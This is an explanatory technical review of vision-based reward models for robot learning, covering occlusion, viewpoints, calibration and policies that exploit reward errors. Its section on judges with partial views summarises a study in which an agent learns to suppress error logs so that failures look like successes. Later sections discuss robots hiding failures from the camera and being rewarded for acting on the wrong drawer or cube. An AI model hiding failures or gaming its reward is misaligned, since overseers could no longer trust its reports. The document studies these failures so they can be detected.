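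Image-based visual servoing (IBVS) with the current interaction matrix would move the corner in a straight line, which keeps it in view because a straight line between two points inside a rectangular image never crosses the border. But the camera would retreat, in this case from 80 cm to about 4.6 m.

Gans and Hutchinson simulated a 160° roll under both controllers, with perfect measurements and the target's points far from the image centre. Under PBVS the camera moved smoothly, but some of the points left its view. IBVS kept the points in view, but the camera would have retreated almost three metres, probably further than many robot arms can reach. They therefore built a controller that switches between the two.

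A servo that loses its features usually stops or fails visibly, because it can't compute the next motion. A reward model that receives a picture of the back of a gripper still returns a score. Krack and colleagues' model, for example, scores every pair of camera images, whatever they show. Training then treats the score like any other reward, even when the images lack the evidence needed to support it.

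### Evidence that doesn't reach the reward model

A robot's hand tends to cover an object while handling it, which is often when the outcome is decided. *RMTL* notes that the gripper may hide a cube from one camera, that a close-up leaves out the wider scene, and that a wide view loses the details of contact.

A reward model that receives video can sometimes use earlier frames to infer where a hidden object is. If the cube was between the fingers before the hand covered it, it is probably still there. This inference is least reliable as the fingers close, because a cube that slips away may stay hidden until the hand moves.

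A camera on the robot's wrist adds a different problem because the policy's own motion affects the evidence the reward model receives. In the formula y = C(x), the state x includes the camera's pose, so moving the wrist changes both the scene and the view of it. This also happens in visual servoing with a camera on the arm, but there the control law is fixed, whereas a learned policy can change how it moves the camera if doing so earns more reward.

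Keeping a target in view is hard even for a policy that has learned to do it. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering the View*, trained policies to control two working arms and a third arm that carried the only camera. In simulation, they placed obstacles between the camera and whatever the robot needed to see. All the training demonstrations included obstacles that appeared at set stages of the task, and under those conditions the best policy completed 70% of attempts. When obstacles appeared at unexpected times, and often more frequently, it completed 20%. Moving the camera to regain sight of the target did not guarantee success. These policies imitated people and had no reward model, so their failures can't result from optimizing a reward.

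Decisive moments can also fall between the sampled frames, which for Robometer are five seconds apart in a 35-second video. If an event lasts half a second, happens at a random time and leaves no later trace, the chance that a frame captures it is 0.5/5, or 10%. With 32 frames, it is still only about 44%. Adding cameras that record at the same instants doesn't improve these odds.

Scoring single frames removes all evidence of motion. *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to run, using a task reward for forward speed. The robot's average return was 648 out of a possible 1,000. Adding a VLM-RM reward, which compares single images with a sentence, reduced the return to 15. The paper attributes this to the robot learning to repeat the pose that looks most like running, whereas running requires the legs to alternate. The paper's own method, which scores video,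 reached 749.

### Scores from different cameras

Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed comparison of viewpoints for a robot reward model in *AnyviewMeter*. They first tested the original Robometer on a simulated task of picking up a cube. With the best camera, the correlation between its scores and the task was 0.788. Averaging the scores from the best and worst cameras reduced the correlation to 0.434, and averaging all five cameras gave 0.501, because an average gives a poor view the same weight as a good one.

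They then fine-tuned Robometer separately on four tasks, using progress labels from 0 to 1 based on the simulator's true state. When they moved a single camera far outside the range of directions used in training, the average error rose from 0.074 to 0.163 on a pushing task and from 0.059 to 0.112 on peg insertion. It barely changed on picking and stacking, so sensitivity to the viewpoint depends heavily on the task.

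The table shows the average error for these distant cameras. In the two-camera tests, the second camera always had the same fixed viewpoint.

| Task | One camera | Two cameras, scores averaged | Two cameras, processed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 0.099 | 0.101 | 0.034 |
| Push a cube | 0.163 | 0.111 | 0.043 |
| Stack cubes | 0.135 | 0.143 | 0.045 |
| Insert a peg | 0.112 | 0.076 | 0.031 |

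The model in the last column combines both images before scoring, so it can rely on whichever camera shows the relevant detail. It also receives the cameras' positions and directions, but these matter less than combining the images, because a version without them still had an error of only 0.037 on the picking task.

On a real robot, Tu and colleagues found almost no difference between a fixed camera and a wrist camera, with errors of 0.104 and 0.107. But the recordings were all demonstrations, and the progress labels came from elapsed time, so the result can't show which camera is better for detecting a failed grasp. *Multiview Progress Prediction of Robot Activities* (2026) did find a difference on a robot with one camera on its head and others on its arms. The head camera was generally more accurate, and the paper suggests that the arm cameras had partial or blocked views. On a cabinet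 task, the error was 5.90% with the head camera alone and 4.11% with all three cameras.

The viewpoint can also affect what a policy learns. Luo, Zhang and colleagues trained humanoid robots with the task reward plus a reward computed from video, and compared four camera directions. On a difficult sitting task, where a return of 750 counts as success, the average return was 724 with one side view and 452 with the worst view. They explain that the distance between the robot and the chair is easier to judge from the side. Choosing one of the four views at random for each video gave 757. For running, the best view averaged 875, though it was poor for sitting. Each average comes from three training runs whose results varied widely, so chance may account for some of these differences.

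All these comparisons vary the whole viewpoint. None hides a known part of an object while keeping everything else the same, so they don't measure the effect of occlusion by itself.

### How confident is the score?

A reward model could at least signal when its evidence is poor. Krack and colleagues use two cameras partly because they expect occlusion to make reward predictions worse. As a measure of confidence, they also estimate the probability that one image shows a state with a higher true reward than another. They calculate it by dividing the difference between the two images' scores by a constant T and putting the result into the Bradley–Terry formula.

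They fit T on one part of their evaluation data so that the probabilities match how often the first state is really better. On the rest, the probabilities were off by 4.3 percentage points on average. A more flexible formula reduced this to 0.1 points.

Those are good results, but they come mostly from scenes where everything relevant was visible, and Krack and colleagues did not test occluded scenes separately. Suppose the object is hidden in one pair of images out of 50, and the stated probability for those pairs is 40 points too high. That adds at most 0.8 points to the average error. The calculation groups pairs with similar probabilities, and errors in opposite directions cancel within a group, so the hidden pairs may add nothing if the model is slightly underconfident about the clear pairs grouped with them.

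The formula's confidence depends only on the difference between two images' scores, not on how much evidence the images contain. If an image of a hand covering a cup happens to score 2T higher than a clear image of the cup on the table, the formula gives 88% confidence that the first state is better, even though the cup could be anywhere under the hand. It gives 50% for two identical images, which is sensible when nothing distinguishes them, but the hidden states may still have very different rewards.

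### Judges who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what a policy learns when its reward is fitted to comparisons made by judges who don't see everything. The 2017 work on human preferences also trained policies on a reward fitted to comparisons.

Let G be the true value of an attempt. The judge sees only some observations of the attempt and assigns a probability to each thing that might have happened. G_obs is the average true value of those possibilities, weighted by their probabilities, and measures how good the attempt looks. J(π) and J_obs(π) are the averages of G and G_obs over all the attempts a policy π makes, so they measure how good the policy is and how good it looks. Lang and colleagues show that training favours the policy with the highest J_obs if comparisons are unlimited, observations depend only on the state,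 and the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

They define two errors for each attempt:

E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)
E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

E⁺ is how much the judge overestimates the attempt, and E⁻ is how much the judge underestimates it. Comparing a policy with a reference policy then gives two kinds of failure:

- In deceptive inflation, the average E⁺ and J_obs are both higher than for the reference policy. The policy looks better partly because the judge overestimates it more.
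- In overjustification, the average E⁻ and J are both lower than for the reference policy. The policy gives up some real value to avoid being underestimated.

Neither definition requires the policy to intend anything.

Suppose the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best. Then the best-looking policy must show at least one of these failures relative to the truly best one. For any policy, J_obs − J equals the average E⁺ minus the average E⁻. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises J_obs and lowers J, so this difference must increase. That requires the average E⁺ to rise, which is deceptive inflation, or the average E⁻ to fall, which is overjustification.

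The paper's example is a software agent that installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. The judge sees only a log, and the agent can suppress error messages. The total reward is 1 for installing the driver and stopping, and 11 for installing both. If CUDA fails, the total is −4, or −5 if the agent also hides the error, though the paper lets the penalty for hiding vary.

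Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the judge assigns a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90% chance that it stopped after the driver. The judge's expected value for such a log is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4.

| What the agent does | True average value | How good it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
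| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Training selects the agent that hides errors. With these values, hiding remains the best-looking choice until the judge's suspicion exceeds 83%.

A very suspicious judge creates the opposite problem. If the CUDA installation succeeds only 30% of the time, trying it openly is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should stop after the driver and receive 1. But if the judge is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure, stopping looks worth −4.4. Training then selects for overjustification, where the agent openly tries an installation that will probably fail.

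Lang and colleagues ran a version of this example with a simulated judge, and the agent switched from hiding errors to logging them at the predicted level of suspicion. They also tried telling the learning algorithm what the judge could see and what it believed. In three of four test settings, this produced the best policy where ordinary training had not. This approach can't always work, because some facts never affect the judge's choices. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the judge's comparisons can't show how it would value those two cases separately.

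### Could a robot learn to hide a failure?

The short proof also applies when a VLM is the judge, provided its scores are on the same scale as the true value. But it covers every kind of scoring error, including the full marks a model gave to a closed drawer in plain view, so it doesn't specifically predict that a robot will block the camera.

Whether blocking the camera increases a robot's reward depends on how the reward model scores an unclear picture. Suppose a robot succeeds in 40% of its attempts to put a cup on a saucer. The model gives 0.9 to a visible success, 0.1 to a visible failure and 0.6 when the gripper hides the cup. The robot averages 0.42 if it leaves the cup visible and 0.6 if it hides it. Leaving the cup visible gives a higher average only when the robot succeeds more than 62.5% of the time, so the incentive to hide is strongest early in training, when most attempts fail.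 If hidden cups scored 0.1 instead, the robot could gain by lifting a correctly placed cup towards the camera, at the risk of dropping it.

These numbers are invented, and none of the robot studies above measured how a VLM scores the same outcome with and without an object hidden. The incentives suggest that a policy could learn to hide evidence from a VLM reward, but none of these studies shows one doing so. Tu and colleagues didn't train a policy on their reward, and Luo, Zhang and colleagues controlled the cameras themselves. The closest observed case is the simulated gripper of 2017, which only appeared to grasp its object, but people rather than a VLM judged those clips.

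An experiment could directly test whether a policy learns to hide its failures from the camera. Luo, Huang and colleagues measured visibility in their simulator by counting how many of the target's pixels the camera could see with and without an obstacle. A similar count could track how much of the object the robot's arm hides while a policy trains on a VLM reward, and the simulator could record the true outcome of each attempt. If failed attempts became harder to see as the reward rose, and a policy trained on the true reward showed no such change, that would be evidence of learned hiding.

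## Robots that learned to act on the wrong object

A robot can earn reward for a failure that the camera plainly shows. If a robot is told to open the middle drawer and opens the upper one instead, the video still looks much like a success. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues call this a wrong-object failure, in which the robot performs the instructed action on an object the instruction did not name and fails the requested task. When they trained policies on learned visual rewards, successes and wrong-object failures often rose together.

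### The drawer task

A simulated arm faces a cabinet with three drawers, and the upper one is already partly open. The instruction is "open the middle drawer". After each attempt, a program reads the positions of the drawers from the simulator and assigns one of three labels:

- success, if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open
- wrong-object failure, if the task fails and the upper drawer has opened more than 20 mm further
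- other failure, in all remaining cases

The reward models don't receive these positions, only the instruction and eight frames from a camera.

Luo, Xu and colleagues started from a diffusion policy, a neural network that turns random noise into a short sequence of arm movements by refining it in several steps. It had learned only from demonstrations. In 512 test attempts, it succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. They then trained copies of this policy with reinforcement learning, for 40 rounds of 126 attempts each. The copies differed in their reward:

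- Robometer's predicted probability of success at the last frame
- RoboReward-8B's expected score on its scale from 1 to 5, converted to a scale from 0 to 1
- the return from Robometer's published training recipe, which charges a cost for every step, adds the predicted progress, and stops once the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6
- true completion, which is the final opening of the middle drawer divided by 54 mm, with a maximum of 1

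True completion is the ground-truth control. An increase in wrong-object failures alone would not show that the reward caused it, because a policy that learns to pull harder on handles could open more drawers of every kind, including the correct ones. The table shows the changes after training, in percentage points.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failure | Upper drawer opened, whatever the outcome |
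|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Robometer's recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

The margins of error are 3 to 5 points, so the 1.6-point increase under true completion could be chance, but the increases under the learned rewards are too large to be chance. The researchers trained five runs each with Robometer and true completion, then later repeated the comparison with three more of each. Wrong-object failures rose by 7.4 to 13.5 points in the eight Robometer runs, and by no more than 4.1 points in any of the eight true-completion runs.

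The success rate also overstates how well the policies trained on Robometer perform. An attempt counts as a success if the middle drawer is open, even if the robot opened the upper drawer too. Across the eight runs, about half of Robometer's gain in success came from attempts that opened both drawers. With true completion as the reward, about three quarters of the gain came from attempts that left the upper drawer alone.

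A second drawer layout, where the starting policy had already trained on learned rewards, gave a similar but smaller effect. Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8, while rewarding true completion step by step raised success by 13.3 and left wrong-object failures about the same. The researchers also compared attempts from the same random seeds before and after the five Robometer runs. Of the attempts that had previously ended in some other failure, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes turned into wrong-object failures, and 50 changed the other way. Training therefore mostly turned ineffective attempts into ones that opened a drawer, and a large share of those opened the wrong drawer.

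### The same policies on a physical arm

Luo, Xu and colleagues set up a full-size copy of the cabinet in front of a Franka Research 3 arm and ran the policies from the first layout without further training. They tested the starting policy, three policies trained on Robometer and three trained on true completion. They ran 120 trials per condition and shuffled the order in every round. Success now required an opening of at least 6 cm.

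| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failure |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The policies trained on Robometer acted on the wrong drawer more often than they completed the task. The two kinds of trained policy look about equally good by success rate alone, with 21 and 24 successes. The 14-point gap in wrong-object failures has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so the direction of the effect on real hardware is fairly clear but its size is uncertain.

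The learned reward was also wrong about real footage. On the starting policy's trials, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.34, wrong-object failures 0.59 and other failures 0.01. These averages include only 13 successes and 10 wrong-object failures.

### Stacking the wrong cube

The second task is to place a bright red target cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube, either blue or a similar red, lies nearby. An attempt succeeds if the target cube rests on the block and the gripper has let go. If the decoy ends up on the block instead, the attempt is a wrong-object failure.

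The starting policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy, so it chose a cube mostly by its position on the table. When the cubes were swapped, it usually stacked the other one. In the drawer task, training could turn an ineffective attempt into either kind of drawer-opening. In the stacking task, a preference for one position directly determines whether the policy stacks the right cube or the wrong one.

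Robometer's scores depended on position too. With the near-red decoy, the correct cube averaged 0.55 from the first position and 0.73 from the second. The decoy averaged 0.52 and 0.67. Moving a cube to the second position raised the score by at least 0.15, while replacing the decoy with the correct cube raised it by at most 0.06.

Luo, Xu and colleagues trained policies in three arrangements:

| Position of the correct cube | Decoy | Wrong-object failures before | After Robometer training |
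|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | 20% | 69% |
| Second | Near-red | 18% | 0% |
| First | Near-red in half the attempts, blue in the rest | 18% | 0% |

In the first arrangement, the decoy occupied the position that Robometer scored higher, and the policy learned to stack it. Swapping the cubes removed the problem. In the third arrangement, the blue decoy removed it, because Robometer gave stacked blue cubes only 0.12 to 0.17, which made the decoy's position a poor choice whenever the decoy was blue. The policy chose the same position for both colours, so it stopped stacking the near-red decoy as well. Success reached 84% or more in both arrangements where the failures vanished, and training on true success eliminated wrong-object stacks in all three.

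The researchers predicted these outcomes before training, using a formula based on the scores of the starting policy's attempts. The swap is worrying for someone choosing a reward model because a test with the cubes in one arrangement would have shown no fault.

### When training could only choose among fixed options

The main experiments adjusted all 251.7 million parameters of the network that generates the movements. In another set of experiments that required less compute, Luo, Xu and colleagues left the network unchanged and trained only the choice among 24 fixed sets of starting noise. Each set produces somewhat different movements, so this training only selects among behaviours the network can already produce.

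Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of these 20 runs, including all five drawer runs with Robometer. In one of them, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64, while successes fell from 12 to 4. The same procedure reached 54 successes when the reward was true completion, so good options were available.

The rest of the runs show that the fault depends on the combination of reward model and task. LIV, the older model that compares an image with a sentence, increased wrong-object failures in all four of its stacking runs when the decoy was blue, a colour Robometer easily rejected. It did not clearly increase them in any of its six drawer runs.

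These experiments also provided 4,464 drawer attempts for testing the success detector in Robometer's recipe, which fires when the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. It fired on 73% of real successes, 89% of wrong-object failures and 2% of other failures. On average, it fired at step 236 of 300 for the wrong drawer and step 295 for the right one. The recipe penalizes every step, so stopping earlier reduces the total penalty, and opening the wrong drawer could score higher than doing the task. The attempts came from policies trained on Robometer, so the detector may behave differently on an untrained policy's attempts.

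### Why the accuracy check missed it

Before using a reward model, an engineer would normally check whether it can tell successes from failures. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. A model that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that scores every success above every failure has 1.

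On the starting policy's 512 drawer attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850, which looks good. But when Luo, Xu and colleagues compared successes with wrong-object failures alone, the figure was 0.539, barely better than guessing. The two results fit together because the overall figure is a weighted average:

A_all = λ A_wrong + (1 − λ) A_other

A_wrong is the AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures, A_other is the AUROC for successes against other failures, and λ is the share of failures that are wrong-object failures. The starting policy had 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, so λ is 72/424, or about 0.17:

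0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

Most of the other failures accomplished little, and Robometer scored them far below the successes. They make up 83% of the failures, so they dominate the average. Even a model that scored every wrong-object failure above every success would have an AUROC of about 0.76 on these attempts.

In the second drawer layout, Robometer tended to score wrong-object failures higher than successes, with an AUROC of 0.372 between the two over nearly 21,000 attempts from before, during and after training. The overall AUROC was still 0.813. Of the 16 highest-scoring attempts, 13 were wrong-object failures, so watching a handful of top-scoring videos would have revealed more than the overall AUROC did.

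Engineers also commonly check whether the true success rate rises during training. That check would have caught the Assemble-Nut failure, where predicted reward rose while success stayed at zero, but it doesn't work here because success did rise. To catch wrong-object failures, an engineer would have to know in advance to count them separately.

### Which drawer did the instruction name?

A high score for the wrong drawer could come from a poor view of the cabinet. To test whether the instruction affected the score, Luo, Xu and colleagues took 3,584 recorded drawer attempts and changed only the text that Robometer received. The table gives Robometer's average scores.

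| Instruction given to Robometer | Attempts that opened the middle drawer | Attempts that opened only the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| Open the bottom drawer | 0.761 | 0.641 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.012 | 0.017 |

The columns follow the paper's outcome labels, so "only" means the middle drawer did not open far enough to count as a success. Attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher when the instruction named the top drawer, although the scores should have reversed. With the instruction about a cup, every score fell to almost zero. Robometer's score therefore depends on whether the task is to open a drawer, but hardly on which drawer. RoboReward-8B had the same weakness. With the instruction to open the top drawer, it gave the middle-drawer attempts an average of 4.91 out of 5 and the top-drawer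 attempts 4.83.

This is surprising because Robometer's developers had found the same kind of fault in RoboReward and shown that their own model did better. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used each model to train a real robot arm to take a bowl from a dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. RoboReward often gave 5 out of 5 when the robot handled another object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the wrong behaviour. During training, RoboReward correctly detected 6 successes and falsely detected 45, while Robometer correctly detected 18 and had no false detections. The robot's success rate rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer.

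Robometer may have passed one test and failed the other because the objects in the one it failed look more alike. A bowl looks different from the other things on a table, as a blue cube does from a red one. The middle and upper drawers differ mainly in position, and the near-red cube differs from the target only in shade.

Robometer's training data probably contributed. Its wrong-task examples pair an instruction with a video of a different task, and Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues drew them from across the whole dataset. If the instruction is about a drawer and the video shows someone folding a towel, the model can reject the pair without telling one drawer from another. Luo, Xu and colleagues recommend adding videos in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene, but they did not retrain a reward model to test whether this would be enough.

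### Mismatched points in visual servoing

IBVS has a similar weakness. To compute the image error, the software must match every point in the current image with the right point in the goal image. If a match is wrong, the controller works to reduce the wrong error.

In *A Visual Servoing Control Law that is Robust to Image Outliers* (2003), Comport, Pressigout and colleagues had a robot position a camera in front of twelve white dots, and deliberately swapped two of them when matching the dots to their target positions. No camera pose could then put every dot at its assigned position, so the controller could only find a compromise.

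With the standard control law, the camera oscillated and had not settled after 2,500 iterations, when it was 86 mm from its goal. A second version gave less weight to points with unusually large errors. The camera moved smoothly and stopped with only a small image error, but it was 73 mm from the goal and more than 12° off in rotation. A third version, which could reduce a point's weight to zero, discarded the swapped dots, and the camera stopped less than 1 mm from the goal.

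The smooth run that ended 73 mm away is the most similar of these to the drawer result, because its motion showed no sign of a fault. With the standard controller, an engineer would at least have noticed the oscillation and known something was wrong.

A consistent mismatch can be even harder to notice. Suppose a camera has to stop in front of the middle of several identical drawers, spaced 20 cm apart, using the four corners of the drawer's front as features. If the software picks the corners of the upper drawer instead, the controller can bring all four to their desired positions in the image. The image error is then zero, but the camera is 20 cm too high. Reducing the weight of outliers doesn't help, because the four wrong matches are consistent with each other. That worked with the dots because ten correct matches outnumbered two wrong ones. Even when most matches are correct, according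 to *Improvements in robust 2D visual servoing*, the method may miss mismatches if the camera starts far from its goal and all the errors are large.

Comparing whole images avoids explicit matching, but extra objects can cause problems. *DFBVS* (2022) considers a goal image that shows an object alone and a current image that shows it surrounded by other objects. It argues that a controller based on the whole image cannot reach the target view because the images differ too much. Its own controller uses a neural network to find and match individual points.

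The comparison with Robometer is imperfect. A mismatched servo has a large error at the correct pose and would move away from it. Robometer scored the right and wrong drawers almost equally in the first layout, so training made both outcomes more frequent, much like a servo with two zero-error poses, only one of which is correct. The near-red cube is a better match for a swapped point, because in one arrangement the wrong cube scored higher and replaced the right one.

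Second, a servo's matches are explicit, so an engineer can draw lines between the current and desired points on a screen and see that two of them cross. Robometer has no list of matches between words and objects to inspect, so researchers found the fault only when they changed the instruction or labelled the outcomes separately.

### How common is this?

The experiments are strong evidence that the reward caused the extra wrong-object failures, because the policies, tasks and training methods were otherwise the same. They don't measure how often this happens in robot training generally.

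Luo, Xu and colleagues fully trained policies on only two simulated tasks, with between one and eight runs per reward. They tested RoboReward-8B and Robometer's recipe on one drawer layout, and ran only the drawer task on a physical arm. Each policy was small and built for a single task. A general-purpose policy that already follows instructions well might rarely touch the wrong drawer, so training would have less of that behaviour to reinforce.

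The set-ups also made mistakes likely. The upper drawer was already partly open, and half of the stacking demonstrations used the decoy. For the main drawer experiment, the researchers tried twelve layouts and chose one where the starting policy sometimes succeeded but often failed. These choices are reasonable for studying a failure, but they probably make it more common than it would be in a kitchen where the drawers start closed and every demonstration uses the right object.

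## How training finds the reward model's errors

A servo controller encounters a flaw in its error measure only when the flaw lies on the path its fixed rule produces. A robot that learns from a reward tries many behaviours and repeats the ones that score well, so it can also find flaws that a single path would miss.

Suppose one attempt in 1,000 ends in a failure that the reward model gives full marks. Someone who watches a few dozen videos before training will probably not see one. In the main drawer experiment of *CriticHack*, each policy trained on 5,040 attempts. Even if the policy never changed, about five of those attempts would be failures with full marks, and the chance of having none would be under 1%. Training also makes the movements that led to full marks more likely, so later rounds would contain more of these failures.

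### How scores change the mix of behaviours

A standard model of training says how much more common a high-scoring behaviour becomes. Let π₀(τ) be the probability that the starting policy produces the execution τ, π(τ) the probability under the new policy, and r(τ) the execution's score. Training maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

Σ π(τ) r(τ) − β Σ π(τ) log(π(τ)/π₀(τ))

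The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and it grows as the policy moves away from the original. The constant β sets how heavily the change is penalised, so a large 1/β means strong optimisation.

The best policy under this objective is

π*(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take the logarithm of both sides and solve for the score, which gives r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z. Put this into the objective, and the terms with π₀ cancel:

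β log Z − β Σ π(τ) log(π(τ)/π*(τ))

The first term doesn't depend on the new policy. The sum is again a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. The objective is therefore highest at π*.

Training multiplies the probability of each execution by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. At 1/β = 3, this increases the ratio of the probability of an execution that scores 1 to that of one that scores 0 by a factor of about 20.

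Luo, Xu and colleagues apply this formula to whole outcomes, such as all the attempts that open the wrong drawer. When optimisation is weak, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the new share of an outcome c is approximately

p(c) ≈ p₀(c) (1 + (r̄_c − r̄)/β)

where r̄_c is the outcome's mean score and r̄ is the mean over all attempts. An outcome therefore becomes more common if its mean score is above the average. A failure doesn't have to outscore success, and if most attempts score close to zero, it doesn't have to score very high either.

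Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the mean. Suppose one outcome always scores 0.6, while another scores 0.2 in half its executions and 0.9 in the other half, for a mean of 0.55. At 1/β = 0.1, the formula slightly favours the first. At 1/β = 10, it multiplies the second by about ten times as much as the first, because of the executions that score 0.9.

### Two drawer layouts

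The drawer task illustrates the formula with real scores. In the first layout, the starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, with a mean Robometer score of 0.64. It opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%, with a mean of 0.61, and its other failures averaged about 0.18. In the second layout, successes made up 23.0% of attempts and averaged 0.63, wrong-object failures made up 16.6% and averaged 0.70, and the rest averaged about 0.13.

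The table shows the shares that the formula gives if every attempt scores exactly the mean for its outcome.

| Strength 1/β | First layout: success | First layout: wrong object | Second layout: success | Second layout: wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 17% | 14% | 23% | 17% |
| 1 | 23% | 18% | 30% | 23% |
| 3 | 36% | 27% | 40% | 36% |
| 10 | 61% | 37% | 40% | 59% |
| 30 | 75% | 25% | 15% | 85% |

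At first, success and wrong-object failures rise together in both layouts, because both score far above the ineffective attempts they replace.

The layouts diverge once most of the ineffective attempts are gone. In this simplified calculation, an outcome becomes more common while it scores above the current average, which rises during training. In the second layout, successes have a mean score of 0.63 and wrong-object failures 0.70. The average passes 0.63 at a strength of about 6, when success has reached about 45%. Successes then become rarer, while wrong-object failures keep becoming more common. In the first layout, successes have the higher mean, so wrong-object failures eventually become rarer.

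That last part is fragile because the means in the first layout differ by only 0.03 and the scores of the two outcomes overlap almost completely. Under strong optimisation, the result would depend on which outcome had the very highest scores.

Success and wrong-object failures both rose throughout training. In the second layout, Luo, Xu and colleagues tested the policies after every ten rounds of Robometer training. Success had risen by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4 points, and wrong-object failures by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8, so stopping early would have led to fewer wrong-object failures but also a smaller gain in success.

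Success fell in some of the experiments that trained only the choice among 24 sets of starting noise, including the run that ended with 54 wrong-object failures in 64 attempts. In another run, wrong-object failures rose from 14 to 53 out of 64 and successes fell from 10 to 4, though the drop in successes is within the margin of error. Optimisation was strong in these experiments. Across the five drawer runs with Robometer, the trained policies' choices were about as narrow as if they had used only three of the 24 sets.

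### How well the formula predicted training

For the fully trained policies, the researchers reweighted the starting policy's 512 attempts and chose β so that the average reward rose by as much as it had in training. The size of the reward increase was therefore an input to the formula, which predicted only which outcomes produced it. They also tested a small success classifier trained on simulator labels, both alone and multiplied by Robometer's score. All figures are changes in percentage points.

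| Layout and reward | Success, predicted | Success, measured | Wrong object, predicted | Wrong object, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, Robometer | +9.7 | +10.0 | +7.2 | +10.2 |
| First, true completion | +14.3 | +14.5 | −2.5 | +1.9 |
| Second, Robometer | +4.1 | +8.4 | +3.9 | +3.8 |
| Second, classifier | +33.3 | +15.9 | −5.8 | −1.1 |
| Second, Robometer × classifier | +27.7 | +15.5 | −5.0 | −0.6 |

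The formula correctly predicted the direction of every change that was larger than its margin of error. Its predictions of size are less reliable. For the two rewards that used the classifier, it predicted about twice the improvement in success that training achieved.

Misses like these are unsurprising because the formula treats the probability of each execution as separately adjustable, whereas an update to a neural network changes many behaviours at once. The formula also only reweights attempts the starting policy made, while training can produce new ones. A behaviour that never appeared in the 512 attempts gets a predicted share of zero, however highly the reward model would score it.

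The formula fits the choice among 24 noise sets better because the policy actually selects from fixed options in that case. Across 26 combinations of training run and test condition, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success.

Applying the simple rule also takes some judgement. When the researchers swapped the cubes in the stacking task, Robometer gave wrong-object stacks a mean score of 0.52, against 0.34 for all attempts. A comparison with the overall average would therefore predict more wrong-object stacks, but training eliminated them. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so stacking the decoy competed with stacking the target, and target stacks scored 0.73. Luo, Xu and colleagues therefore compare an outcome with the executions that the policy can replace it with, which are all attempts in the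 drawer task but only target stacks in the stacking task.

With those comparisons, the rule predicted the right direction in all seven full-training set-ups that used an unmodified reward model or recipe, and five of these predictions came before training. One of them concerned RoboReward-8B, which gave wrong-object failures an average of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as successes. Its average for all attempts was 0.79. Someone still has to work out which behaviours compete before using the rule, and the obvious choice would have been wrong for the swapped cubes.

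### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

If training exploits errors, a more accurate reward model should produce better policies. Lee and colleagues found support for this in a correlation of 0.83 between reward model accuracy and policy performance. They saved versions of a reward model at several stages of its training, then used each version, along with the untrained base model, to train policies to convergence on three simulated tasks.

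Their results on a physical arm are consistent with this. RoboReward 8B trained better policies than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on both the monkey task and the drawer task, and was also more accurate on their benchmark. However, this compares only two reward models.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues also report large gains. Besides the bowl task, they trained a robot on a two-stage task and used the reward model to determine when to start the second stage. Success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward, whose errors also triggered the second stage at the wrong times.

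A simulation experiment compared three versions of Robometer on two unfamiliar tasks. The policy learned fastest with the version that best ranked attempts by quality (Kendall's τ of 0.92, against 0.63 and 0.74 for the others).

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2025), which Luo, Xu and colleagues cite, proves that a reward model's low error on its training data does not guarantee low regret. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best possible one.

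The reweighting formula shows how this can happen. The failure described earlier occurs once in 1,000 attempts and scores 1. Suppose the starting policy also succeeds in 20% of attempts, with a score of 0.7. The rare failure adds only 0.001 to the reward model's average error, and a test on 512 attempts has a 60% chance of missing it. The reweighted policy produces about one such failure for every 80 successes at 1/β = 3, but about 40 for every success at 1/β = 30.

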